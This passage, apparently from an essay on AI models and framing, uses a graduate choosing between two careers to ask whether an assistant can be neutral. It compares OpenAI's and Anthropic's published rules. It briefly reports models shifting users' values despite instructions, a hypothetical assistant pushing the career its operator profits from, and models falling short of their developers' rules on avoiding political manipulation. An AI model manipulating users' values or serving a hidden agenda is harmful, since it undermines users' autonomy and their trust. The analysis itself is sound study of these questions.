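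OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions. The most recent, dated 18 August 2026, covers relationships with teenage users, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, and its summary mentions no change to the rules on steering. An October 2025 revision discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

OpenAI has also ruled out steering users for good causes, at least as the model's own aim. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, and gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. A model that followed this would not treat the world's need for more service as a reason to push the graduate towards career B.

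Anthropic relies less on rules. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, it favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious, judgement may be unreliable or people could exploit flexibility. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training. Anthropic's approach is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant, while OpenAI's ban on agendas is closer to a path-specific objective, because the ban restricts what the model aims at.

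A ban on agendas covers an assistant whose operator profits from career A, but not one that has no agenda and happens to mention rent first. The model's own judgement could in principle cover that case, but a user cannot easily check how the model will exercise it. An assistant's loyalties to its developer and its user can also conflict. A commentary presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticises the constitution for avoiding the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to users comparing it with competitors.

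Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models for compliance, using other language models as judges. GPT-4.1 complied 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired that model from ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence that compliance needs testing than of how current models behave.

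### Can an assistant be neutral?

Any answer to the graduate has to mention something first and leave something out. If this makes every wording a frame, whether an assistant can be neutral about her values depends on what "neutral" means.

An assistant might count as neutral if the graduate's values end up where they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, but admit that "nothing" is hard to define in practice. Without the assistant, the graduate might have received a refusal, used a search engine or asked her parents. If her parents would have talked her weight down to 0.3, an assistant that leaves it at 0.5 has influenced her compared with that conversation, but not compared with the weight she started with.

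Giving each consideration equal space does not work much better, because someone still has to choose what counts as a separate consideration. If salary, pension and job security get a line each and service gets one line, income takes up three-quarters of the answer. Instructing the assistant not to promote any values may not be enough either, since the models in Rahman and colleagues' study briefly shifted users' values despite such instructions.

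The assistant could toss a coin to decide whether to mention income or service first. Suppose the graduate ends up with a weight of 0.4 if she hears about income first and 0.6 if she hears about service first. Across many users the average weight is 0.5, so the assistant has no overall lean, but half of the users take career A and half take career B because of a coin toss. The example also shows a limit of Bayes plausibility as a test, since the weights average to the prior, as they would if users were learning about themselves, even though nobody has learned anything.

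A more useful standard is whether the wording changes the decision. If a user's weight stays between 0.55 and 0.7 under every reasonable wording, she always takes career B, so the assistant can be neutral about her choice even though its wording affects her weight. If her weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, no single wording is neutral. The assistant can still describe the choice in more than one way and tell her that her answer seems to depend on the wording. This may help some people. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, most people who saw both wordings gave the same answer to each, though some may only have wanted to look consistent. A user whose answer does change still has to choose, and the last wording she saw may determine her choice.

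Every wording is a frame, but some assistants may steer users more than others. How much an assistant steers depends on how many users would have chosen differently under another reasonable wording, which researchers can measure.

### Where information design still fits

Information design remains a fair description of an assistant and a user under certain conditions:

- **The user's values do not depend on the conversation.** She may be unsure of them, but there has to be something for her to find out. Good evidence would be that different conversations lead her to the same weight and that she still holds it weeks later. A trial week in each career could teach her what she enjoys in the way a first oyster does.
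- **She knows how the assistant chooses its messages.** Li and colleagues could arrange this by copying one prompt into another. Published rules go only part of the way, because to apply Bayes' rule to a sentence she would need to know how likely the assistant was to write it in each state. She needs this less for facts she can check herself.
- **Wording affects her choice only through what it tells her.** Failing that, her choice should at least be the same under any reasonable wording.
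- **What the assistant tells her about her values is accurate as well as balanced.** Users who hear that they care about income should turn out to be happier in career A than users who hear the opposite. The coin toss would fail this test if the weights it produced soon faded.

Many requests meet these conditions well enough, such as a comparison of mortgages or train times. Parts of a more personal conversation can meet them too. Suppose the graduate has settled on a weight of 0.7 and wants to know how much good career B does. She would switch to A only if B's service score were below about 4.7, and evidence on that point is an ordinary signal. But if the assistant has first persuaded her to lower the weight to 0.3, A is worth 6.5 to her and B is worth only 5.2, even with a service score of 8. The same evidence can then no longer change her choice.
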